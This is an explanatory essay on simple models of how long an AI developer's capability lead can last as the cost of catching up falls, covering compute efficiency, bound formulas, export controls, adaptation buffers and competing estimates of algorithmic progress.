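# How long an AI lead can last when catching up gets cheaper: the simple models

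## What a lead is and why reaching the same capability gets cheaper

The developer that first reaches a new level of AI capability usually pays far more for it than those who reach it later. Chips get cheaper, training methods improve, and rivals learn from the leader's success. A company or country with a much smaller budget can therefore often afford later what only the leader could afford at first. Researchers have built simple models of this process to estimate how long a lead in AI can last. In these models, the leader is whoever reaches a capability level first, and a follower reaches it later, usually with less money.

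### Compute and capability

Developers create an AI model, such as those behind chatbots, in a training run. They feed data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the network's parameters (its internal numbers) until it does its task well. Using the finished model, which is called inference, also takes chips. The computing work in both cases is called compute, and researchers measure it in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model whose training run passed 10^25 FLOP.

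Capability rises with compute, but each step up costs a multiple of the last. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an illustrative example in which a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. This is why models of a lead use the ratio between two budgets. A follower that spends $90 million less than the leader has a tenth of the leader's budget if the leader spent $100 million, but 91% of it if the leader spent $1 billion.

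The number of operations in a training run is a poor guide to the capability it produces, because older methods waste many of them. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the number of operations by how efficiently the algorithms and data available at the time turn them into capability. If a new method needs half as many operations for the same result, using it doubles the effective compute of a run with the same number of operations.

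Capability is harder to count. Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and good models soon reach the top of any one benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by stitching many benchmarks together. They give every model a capability C, every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fit all of these at once so that they best reproduce the known scores through

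score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the score changes around that point. Two models can be placed on one scale even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's score is relative to those two. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, about 145, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model that moves from 140 to 150 should therefore go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

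Describing a model's capability with one number is a simplification. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than expected from its overall capability, and that several Claude models did worse than expected on a benchmark that involves images. So a follower can match a leader on the index and still trail it on the tasks that matter to a particular user.

### Months ahead and points ahead

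A lead, or lag, is the calendar time between the leader reaching a capability level and the follower reaching the same level. A capability gap is how far apart the two are at one moment, in index points or in effective compute. Take Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Epoch AI scores it at 157.3, against 162.5 for the best model then available, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That is a gap of about 5 points. The first model at or above K3's score was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so the lead was a little over four months. (K3's score is uncertain by two or three points either way, which at the recent pace of progress is worth about two months.)

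The lead, measured in time, can change even when the gap in capability stays the same. Suppose a follower is 7 points behind a leader, and both gain 7 points a year. The follower is then where the leader was twelve months ago. If both double their pace to 14 points a year, the gap stays at 7 points. But after half a year at the faster pace, the follower is where the leader was only six months earlier, so the lead has halved.

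The frontier, meaning the best model available at each date, has in fact sped up by about that much. Epoch AI's trend line has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer), compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 around April 2024. Ho and colleagues date the change to the same month and estimate that the pace rose by a factor of 1.95. Their detection method is rough, and it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. Still, when the frontier accelerates, a lead that stays the same length in months represents a growing capability gap, so a lead that shrinks in months over this period is not by itself evidence that followers are closing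 in.

Months are also a more reliable measure of a lead than index points. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increment as the step from 85 to 100. Stretching or squeezing the scale changes every gap in points, but it doesn't change the dates on which two developers passed a given level, because the models still rank in the same order.

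### Why the catch-up cost falls

The catch-up cost is what a follower must spend, at a given date, to reach a level that someone has already reached. Pilz and colleagues split it into two conversions. Money buys operations, at a price that depends on the hardware, and operations buy performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms. In symbols, a budget i yields performance

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

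where f_h turns dollars into operations and f_a turns operations into performance. When either function improves, the same p needs a smaller i. The savings multiply: a chip that does twice the work per dollar and a method that needs half the operations cut the cost to a quarter.

Epoch AI estimates that the performance AI developers get per dollar of chips grows by about 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300 does roughly 200 times the work of its P100, for about 5.5 times the P100's 2016 launch price after inflation. At 49% a year, a tenfold fall in cost takes nearly six years, so leads could be very long if better hardware were the only reason costs fell.

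Better algorithms and data account for much of the remaining fall in cost. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Andrej Karpathy estimates that training GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, took 32 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000. In January 2026 he trained a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 benchmarks, using eight newer chips for about three hours, for $73. Chip-hours fell from 5,376 to about 24, partly because the newer chips are faster. Karpathy also credits software that keeps the chips busier, a better procedure for adjusting the parameters, changes to the network's design, and better training text. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, so his result is weak evidence about how fast costs fall near the frontier, but it shows that savings come from many separate sources.

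The leader also passes knowledge to its followers. Its success proves that the thing can be done, which spares them some dead ends, and it can hardly hide that success once it sells a product. Followers also learn its methods from its papers and from employees who leave. If the leader sells access to its model, they can train their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. The leader has some control over how much it reveals. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 when it published the model, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that advances at the leading developers now spread mainly when employees change companies, when information leaks, or when rivals come up with the same idea.

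A brand-new method may be the easiest thing to copy. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which in Amodei's view essentially replicated o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. He argued that nobody had yet spent much on this kind of training, so raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million produced a huge gain, and any developer with a strong base model could join in. He expected that opportunity to end as spending on the method grew.

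### The best model gets dearer while any fixed level gets cheaper

Training frontier models has nonetheless become more expensive. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimate that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown even faster, fivefold a year since 2020. So the cost of the best model rises over time, while the cost of any fixed level of capability falls from the day someone first reaches it.

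Amodei explains how the cost of reaching a given capability can fall while developers spend more. In his example, a twofold gain in efficiency lets a developer score 40% on an imaginary coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million. But a smarter model is worth so much that developers spend the savings, and more, on a more capable one.

The two curves pose different policy problems. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government can judge how close the field is to a milestone by watching the few most expensive training runs. But if it wants to keep a specific ability out of the wrong hands, such as help with engineering smallpox in a garage, it has to deal with more possible builders every year. In these models, a lead is the time between the leader reaching a particular capability level and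 the follower reaching that same level, however far the leader has advanced by then.

A little algebra shows why the leader is normally somewhere else by then. Ho and colleagues relate a model's capability C to its training compute F by

C = k log F + b,

where k is how much capability extra compute adds and b is the quality of the algorithms. (Effective compute in this notation is F × e^(b/k).) Let b rise by an amount Δb. Every developer can now get Δb more capability from the same compute, or the same capability from compute smaller by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Pilz and colleagues call the gain in capability the performance effect and the fall in cost the access effect. One improvement produces both, so the progress that brings last year's level within a follower's reach also carries the leader beyond it. The exception they allow is a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over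 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a leader in that field has nowhere left to go while everyone else catches up.

The cost of a model depends on what is counted. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million, counting only electricity and the training run's share of the chips' depreciation. Buying the hardware outright cost about $800 million. Experiments and failed attempts bring a whole project's compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, and research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost in the four models they examined closely. Leaving these extras out of a comparison of final training runs is mostly fine if they raise the leader's and follower's costs by the same factor, since the ratio between the budgets stays the same. But the comparison is misleading if the follower has to buy a whole cluster for a single run and the leader does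 not.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

People use "algorithmic progress" for two different quantities. Progress at the frontier is how much more capability a leader will get from the same compute next year because methods have improved. Catch-up progress is how much less compute it will take next year to reach a level of capability that someone has already reached. We need the catch-up rate to calculate a limit on how long a lead can last, because the follower is trying to reach a level the leader has already reached.

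Catch-up is also easier to measure than progress at the frontier. Researchers need only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. To measure progress at the frontier, they have to know what last year's methods would have achieved with this year's compute. Usually nobody has trained a model that way, so they train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

If the equation C = k log F + b held exactly, with the same k for everyone, the distinction would hardly matter, because a rise in b would cut the compute needed for every level of capability by the same factor. Ho and colleagues warn that it may not hold. The factor could be larger for a run of 10^25 operations than for one of 10^21, and they lack the data to check. Followers also have help that the leader lacked, such as stronger models to distill from. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their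 main estimate to isolate what the compute in the final training run achieves. That suits their purpose, but a bound on a lead should count distilled models, since a follower that reaches the leader's level by distillation has still caught up. The leader's first attempt may also have been wasteful. If it used extra compute to make up for clumsy methods, the next developer can reach the same level with less compute and no new ideas.

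Distillation and wasteful first attempts both make catch-up faster than progress at the frontier. Savings that grow with scale would have the opposite effect, because the leader has the largest training runs and would gain the most from each improvement. If distillation and early waste matter more, a bound that uses the frontier rate overstates the longest possible lead. But catch-up figures overstate how fast followers catch up, because later developers can tune their models to known benchmarks, and some match a score before they match the capability it is meant to measure.

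### What an upper bound claims

Suppose the leader's training run cost $100 million and a follower has $10 million to spend. The follower can afford the same capability once the catch-up cost falls to $10 million. The wait until then is the upper bound on the lead, and it depends on the ratio of the two amounts and how fast the cost falls. If the follower's budget grows in the meantime, the wait is shorter.

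The bound therefore applies to a follower that wants the capability, is willing to spend its budget on it, and has access to current methods. It does not predict when the follower will catch up. Pilz and colleagues note that plenty of compute does not guarantee a powerful model, because large training runs are hard to engineer and need talented people. In their basic model, every developer has equal access to new methods, but they later drop this assumption because leading developers often find improvements first and keep them private. For a follower without those improvements, the cost of catching up falls more slowly, so the lead can outlast a bound based on equal access.

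A lead can also end much earlier. Some developers publish their models' parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, and a capable spy agency might steal unpublished ones. A follower that obtains a finished model this way pays no training cost, so the bound, which is based only on the cost of training one's own model, doesn't apply. If a follower instead trains its own model and reaches a capability level nine months after it could first afford to, something other than money delayed it, perhaps missing know-how or a decision to spend on something else.

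## The basic bound: how a spending ratio becomes a number of months

Pilz and colleagues model how AI capabilities spread among three kinds of developer. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as a big company that builds AI into its products, spend a fair amount but don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors, such as academics and individuals, have little to spend. An AI model has "Capability X" once its performance passes some threshold. At first nobody can afford to train such a model. As chips and methods improve, the large investor can train one, followed by the secondary actor and eventually by individuals.

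The access effect lets actors with smaller budgets train a model with X, but the performance effect keeps the large investor ahead. By the time the secondary actor can do this, the large investor already has the more advanced Capability Y.

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a plain-language summary of the work, Heim and Pilz call the time before many others can reproduce a new capability the "critical period". This period can be very valuable to the leader when models become useful only above some threshold, because the first developer to cross it may have no competitors until another does. For example, language models had to produce reasonably coherent text before anyone could build a useful chatbot on them.

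Pilz and colleagues draw curves of performance against spending, but they describe them as "merely conceptual" and give no formula for how long this period lasts. They make three simplifying assumptions: every developer's spending stays constant, all developers benefit equally from each improvement, and each can use only the models it trains itself. If we also assume that costs fall at a steady rate, we can derive a formula with simple arithmetic.

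### From a ratio to a wait

Let C be the cost of reaching a capability level on the day the leader first reaches it, and let r be the factor by which that cost falls each year. After t years, reaching the same level costs

C / r^t.

A follower with a fixed budget B can afford this once the cost has fallen to B, which happens when r^t = C/B. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives the longest the lead can last, in years:

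L = ln(C/B) / ln r.

The formula gives the number of times we have to divide C by r to get down to B. If the leader put its whole budget into the training run, C/B is the spending ratio R. In the earlier example of a $100 million leader and a $10 million follower, if the cost falls to a third each year, L = ln 10 / ln 3, which is 2.1 years, or 25 months.

An example from Pilz and colleagues illustrates the formula. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell 200-fold in four years, so r was about 3.8. At that rate, someone with $50 in 2017, a twentieth of the necessary budget, would have had to wait about two years and three months.

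For fixed budgets, the bound comes to:

| Leader's budget as a multiple of the follower's | r = 3 | r = 16 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 50 months | 20 months | 13 months |

The bound depends heavily on the decline rate, and researchers disagree about that rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 for the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency, which includes 3. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI), gives a range of 16 to 60. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At a spending ratio of 10, a decline rate of 10 gives a bound of one year, and the 80% interval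 gives bounds from 7 to 40 months.

These rates measure the yearly fall in computing operations, not dollars. The dollar cost falls faster because a dollar also buys about 49% more computing each year. A rate of 3 in operations becomes about 4.5 in dollars, which cuts the bound at a spending ratio of 10 from 25 months to 18. At a rate of 60, better chips shorten the bound by less than a month.

Each doubling of the spending ratio adds one halving time to the lead, whether the ratio goes from 2 to 4 or from 500 to 1,000. This is because if the leader doubles its budget, the cost of its new model has to halve one more time before the follower can afford it. The halving time is about 8 months at r = 3, 3 months at r = 16 and 2 months at r = 60. An outsider who has to guess at secret budgets and gets the ratio wrong by a factor of two will therefore get the lead wrong by only one halving time.

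A leader that wants its next model to go unmatched for one extra month has to train a more capable one, which takes a budget about 10% larger at r = 3, 26% larger at r = 16 and 41% larger at r = 60. An extra year at r = 60 would take a budget 60 times as large.

### When both budgets grow

Real budgets aren't constant. If the follower's budget grows by a factor g each year, it has B × g^t to spend after t years. It catches up when

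C / r^t = B × g^t,

so that (r × g)^t = C/B. If the leader's budget grows at the same rate, the ratio R stays the same from one generation of models to the next, and the lead on each new capability is

L = ln R / (ln r + ln g).

Dividing a distance by a speed gives the same result. With equal access to methods, the leader always has R times the follower's effective compute, and both developers' effective compute grows by a factor of r × g each year. The lead is the time it takes the follower's effective compute to grow by a factor of R.

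If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute, the bound is 12 months at r = 2 and 8 months at r = 6. With fixed budgets, it is 40 months at r = 2 and 15 months at r = 6. Growing budgets therefore shorten the lead and make it less sensitive to the decline rate, which is the number we know least well.

g and r must use the same units. If g is measured in operations, it already includes the benefit of cheaper chips, so r must be measured in operations too. Combining a fivefold growth in operations with a decline in dollar costs counts the cheaper chips twice.

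Growth in compute may slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger build-outs take longer, although developers could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving those runs a larger share of their existing chips. If growth dropped from fivefold to twofold a year, with r = 3 and a ratio of 10, the bound would rise from 10 months to 15. The leader would slow down too, but the follower would take longer to make up the same tenfold difference.

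The spending ratio may also change. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investments rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the large investors, and conclude that this widened the gap between large investors and everyone else. If the leader's budget triples each year while the follower's doubles, starting from a ratio of 10 and with r = 3, the lead on today's best capability is at most 15 months. In a year the ratio will be 15, and the lead on the best capability at that point can last up to 18 months. Each further year adds almost three months to this limit. The follower still reaches every capability level eventually, but with a longer delay each time.

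### The time a training run takes

So far the formula gives the date on which a follower can afford to catch up. It then has to assemble the chips and data, run the training and finish the model. If this takes d years, the bound becomes

L = d + ln R / (ln r + ln g).

However fast costs fall, the lead cannot drop below the delay d. If a follower has a fixed budget half the size of the leader's, r = 60, and the delay is three months, the lead can last five months. That is the three-month delay plus the two months it takes costs to halve. If costs halved in one month instead, the lead would shrink only to four months.

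This floor applies only to followers that wait for the leader to succeed before they start. Two well-funded rivals often train at the same time, and the second may finish a week after the first. But a follower that wants to distill the leader's model has to wait until that model is finished, and many investors will want proof that something is possible before they fund it.

The delay d also varies between developers. According to Epoch AI, the delays in expanding a developer's stock of compute add up, so they are longer at larger scales. A follower that already owns enough chips can move them from other work and start sooner than one that first has to build a data centre. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* points out that a better algorithm makes future computing more productive but doesn't improve the computing a developer has already done. So a follower that starts today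 doesn't get the full benefit of next month's methods.

### Raising the follower's cost

A government that wants to prolong a lead can make catching up more expensive, for example by restricting the sale of advanced chips. If the follower has to pay k times as much as it otherwise would, its cost after t years is k × C / r^t, and with a fixed budget the bound is

L = ln R / ln r + ln k / ln r.

The second term is the delay the government has added. It applies once to each capability level, and after that the follower has the capability. A tenfold penalty adds 25 months at r = 3, 10 months at r = 16 and 7 months at r = 60. These figures match the table's middle row because paying ten times as much has the same effect on the follower as having a tenth of the money.

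Scharre (2024), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security think tank, estimated such a penalty for the US export controls on AI chips in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*. He calculated that if the threshold stayed where it was and the controls were as effective as possible, developers limited to the older chips that the rules allowed could be paying about ten times as much for training by 2027. The efficiency of language-model algorithms was doubling every eight to nine months, so the 3.3 doublings needed to cancel a tenfold penalty would take 27 to 30 months. This fits Scharre's conclusion that these developers would be only two to three years behind the frontier.

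However, Scharre's penalty grows by about 49% a year if the follower can never buy better chips, so each extra year of controls adds to the delay on the newest capabilities. It adds a little over four months at r = 3 and just over one month at r = 60. This is why Scharre could predict that hardware controls would quickly price a country out of keeping pace with the frontier, but would delay its access to any particular capability by only a few years. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, similarly concludes that controls can delay China's technological progress but can't secure lasting American leadership.

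Such a delay may be worth having, depending on how people use it. Heim and Pilz think it can be rational for governments to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. But the faster costs fall, the shorter the delay a given restriction produces.

### Time to prepare

Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare. They could help operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure rework their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, or invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as sketches, not expert recommendations, but few of them look like they could be finished in a few months.

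Toner wants to use such buffers instead of trying indefinitely to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. At first, governments could watch the large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Control would become more invasive every year and work less well. She thinks falling training costs put AI in the same position.

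Her buffer begins when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before anyone has it. The buffer is therefore the warning time plus the lead, and she proposes to lengthen both. Limited restrictions, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while, delay a capability from becoming widely available. Better forecasting makes the buffer begin earlier. She believed that the buffer for AI that helps novices create known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, partly because OpenAI had said that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help with this.

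The formula is a good argument for forecasting, because six more months of warning add six months to the buffer, however fast costs are falling. A government could also gain six months by making the follower's training more expensive, but it would have to multiply that cost by 1.7 at r = 3, 4 at r = 16 and nearly 8 at r = 60. A forecast only helps if people believe it and act on it, though, and defences against something that already exists are easier to fund.

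How long a buffer lasts also depends on who the follower is, and the attackers' budget may matter less than that of the richest developer willing to publish its model's parameters. If the leader spends $1 billion and r = 16, a terrorist group with $100,000 would have to wait 40 months to develop the same capability itself. But a company with $100 million could get there in 10 months, and if it then published its model's parameters, the group could download them. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) models open release as reducing the time needed to acquire a model to zero, although differences in computing power and expertise can still keep some people from making full use of it. According to Epoch AI, the best models with published parameters have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

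Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. AI could advance so quickly that several new threats arrive at once, or critical infrastructure could prove very hard to secure. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Attackers would then need to spend almost nothing to catch up, because they would already have the model.

### More followers every year

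We can also use the bound to calculate the smallest budget that is enough at each date. If a capability first costs $1 billion and r = 16, a follower needs about $63 million after one year, $4 million after two and $240,000 after three. Only sizeable companies and governments could afford it after one year, but a small business could by the third.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, an American policy research institute, sets out an economic framework for this growing group of actors. Each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth having, and the gap grows between the number who want it and the number the authorities will tolerate. Controls can therefore weaken even if the policy stays the same, because the authorities have to restrain more actors with the same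 rules.

How fast the number of possible followers grows depends on how budgets are distributed. If there are ten times as many organisations with a tenth of the money, the number of possible followers rises as fast as the cost falls, by a factor of 16 a year at r = 16. An inspectorate that had to visit each of them would soon have too few inspectors. Sytsma therefore recommends investing in enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises.

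Measures that raise the cost of acquisition, such as export controls and rules on access to cloud computing, affect only actors for whom the capability is worth about as much as it costs. Others either value it enough to pay the higher price or wouldn't have bought it anyway. Sytsma concludes that these measures gain a limited amount of time and may not contain the capability permanently. But he doesn't think falling costs make a control regime certain to fail, because failure requires three conditions to hold at once, and policy can influence two of them.

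He would use the window to build safeguards at later steps between the model and the harm. An attacker needs more than a model, and some of the other things may stay scarce after the model becomes cheap. For biological weapons, Pilz and colleagues mention controls on laboratory equipment and the screening of DNA orders. Those measures don't depend on r, so they would still work against someone who had caught up completely, provided that the AI didn't also help the attacker get round them.

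### If methods arrive late

The bound's weakest assumption is that followers have the same methods as the leader. Besides keeping new methods private, some leading developers design their own chips, as Google, Meta and Amazon do. Customers may be able to rent those chips, but Pilz and colleagues expect the developers' own teams to get them earlier and more cheaply.

If budgets are fixed and the follower gets each new method m months after the leader, the bound on the lead grows by m months. At a spending ratio of 10, a six-month delay raises the bound from 25 months to 31 if r = 3, and from 7 to 13 if r = 60. Secrecy therefore matters most when costs fall fast, because the delay is then a larger share of the bound.

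A follower that never gets the leader's methods has to do all the research itself. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a developer suddenly left with a tenth of its computing power for experiments, automated researchers and training would take about six times as long to get from one level of capability to another, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Progress that takes the better-equipped developer one year would take the other six, so the gap between them would keep growing. In the basic bound, a follower with a tenth of the compute stays the same number of months behind at every level, but only because it gets someone else's research for free. A later section covers what happens when a leader automates its research and keeps the results to itself.

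Differences between developers' methods also affect the estimates of r. An earlier statistical estimate described by Epoch AI assumed that all developers' software was equally good at any one time, which Epoch now calls "clearly false". The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could have distorted the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. So we can't just add a delay for secrecy to a published decline rate, because the data behind the rate come from developers who were already keeping secrets from each other.

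### If costs fall in steps

The decline is smooth in the formula, but Pilz and colleagues note that better algorithms tend to arrive as separate inventions. Image recognition, for instance, improved through a few changes to the design of neural networks and how people trained them. The measured "halving every nine months" is an average over these jumps.

Jumps in cost matter a lot to a follower that is close behind the leader, but little to one that is far behind. For example, costs might fall tenfold at once every ten months and stay flat in between, which gives the same long-run rate as r = 16. The table gives a wait of three months for a follower with half the leader's budget, but that follower needs one jump, which may come tomorrow or in ten months. A follower with a hundredth of the budget needs two jumps, so it waits between ten and twenty months, and the smooth formula's twenty is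 still a valid limit. For small ratios, the bound is better read as an average than as a maximum.

Some evidence also suggests that a few inventions account for most of the gains, and that their value depends on the size of the training run. Epoch AI discusses experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older network, the LSTM. The transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute at 10^15 operations, and about a twenty-sixth at 30 times that size. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold, but the experiments stopped at 10^18, and nobody has trained an LSTM with anywhere near 10^23 operations.

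If this is right, no single r applies to every capability level, and the two rates in the growing-budget formula may not be independent. Some of the apparently steady progress from new methods would come from developers getting more out of a few old ones as their training runs grew. If growth in compute slowed, the measured decline in cost would slow too, and both changes would lengthen the lead.

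### A budget is more than one training run

In the derivation, the follower spends all its money on one attempt to catch up. No real developer does this, but the bound doesn't change as long as the leader and follower spend the same share of their money on the final run.

The leader and the follower may well spend different shares of their budgets on the final run, though. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that the leader has to pay for research to find new methods, while a follower that learns them second-hand can avoid much of this expense. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's budget but puts a quarter of it into the final run, while the follower puts in half. The leader's run then costs 5 times as much as the follower's, rather than 10 times, which shortens the lead by one halving time.

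Willingness to pay can have the opposite effect. In Sytsma's framework, an actor buys a capability only when it is worth at least as much to the actor as it costs. A company with $100 million may value matching last year's frontier model at only $10 million, especially if it can rent that model from the leader. It will then wait as long as a company with $10 million. A government that considers the same capability vital to its security might spend ten times its usual AI budget, which at r = 16 would let it start ten months sooner.

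## How fast the cost of training to a fixed capability falls

At a spending ratio of 10, the basic bound is 25 months if the decline rate is 3 and 7 months if it is 60. People who write about AI policy use both rates. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives the range as 3 to 60. A legal limit on training compute has to fall at the same rate as the compute needed to train a dangerous model, and such limits would probably stop working if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train one.

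Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others published the lower, older estimate in 2024, after fitting a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho concluded in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that algorithms had improved faster for language models than for other kinds of software, but had mattered less than the growth in compute.

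The interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months is equivalent to a factor of 1.8 to 6.4 a year. This is probably the source of the 2 to 6 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which attributes its range to a 2024 study, so the two don't count as separate evidence. Epoch AI has since used updated data to calculate a wider interval of 1.5 to 64, so even the study behind the figure of 3 is consistent with a factor of 60.

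Aaron Scher of MIRI's technical governance team published the higher number in December 2025. He looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from post-training, the later training stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model.

### A line through the cheapest models

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. He set a threshold at every fifth point of the index. For each threshold, he kept only the models that reached it with less compute than every earlier model that had reached it. He then plotted the compute of these models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitted a straight line. The slope gives the rate at which the training compute needed for that level of capability declined.

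| Index score reached | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute (factor) | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70 | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210 | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17 | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26 | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000 | 8 |

Scher gave no weight to the levels at 50, 55 and 60 points, which had only two record-setters each. He chose the other weights by judgement. He averaged the logarithms of the yearly factors because a plain average would be over 2,500, almost all of it from one level. The weighted result is a 57-fold fall per year, which he rounds to 60. The median across all twelve levels is a 16-fold fall.

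Two rows of the table account for most of the difference. Removing the 45-point level lowers the weighted average from 57 to 25. Removing the 25-point level as well lowers it to 17, close to the median.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 operations to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later and did better with 7.8 × 10^23, an 11-fold reduction, equivalent to 47-fold per year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and produced about seven times as much text on the index, so some of the compute saved in training was used to run the model instead.

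*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had already tried nearly the same method on Epoch's own index. Epoch AI gives the result as a central estimate of 10, with individual estimates from 2 to 400. Ho and colleagues considered that result unreliable and put it in an appendix. They preferred a statistical approach that gave 6, with an interval from 2 to 50. Scher didn't find this approach convincing, because a crucial step in it rests on only twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama.

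### Wasteful first attempts

A commenter on Scher's post argued that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result. Many people believe that these were wasteful first attempts, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. The commenter suggested giving one rate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

Scher reran the analysis without the two models, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the drop in the average was large given that Grok 3 alone probably caused it, and preferred the median.

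Grok 3 shows how a difference in compute between two models can be mistaken for algorithmic progress. It was the first model in the data to reach 45 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, on Epoch AI's estimate, but algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. Even without Grok 3, the line for that level still falls by a factor of over 3,000 a year. In a similar example from Epoch, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

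A wasteful first attempt does shorten a lead, but it is a single saving and not a yearly rate. Suppose the leader used w times as much compute as it needed. A follower gets that factor back at once, and only the rest has to come from better methods:

L = ln(R/w) / ln r.

With R = 10, w = 5 and r = 3, the lead is at most eight months, about the same as with no waste and r = 60. With R = 100, the bound is 33 months with the waste and r = 3, but 13 months with no waste and r = 60, because the follower gets the fivefold saving only once. So a high measured rate may be a fair guide for a follower close behind the leader, but a bad one for a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute.

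The data also leave out many closed models because their developers don't publish enough to estimate their compute. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, and it plausibly needed less compute, which would make the line for that level flatter. But the missing models may include later ones that needed less compute than any in the data. The critic thought omissions would usually make the measured rate too low.

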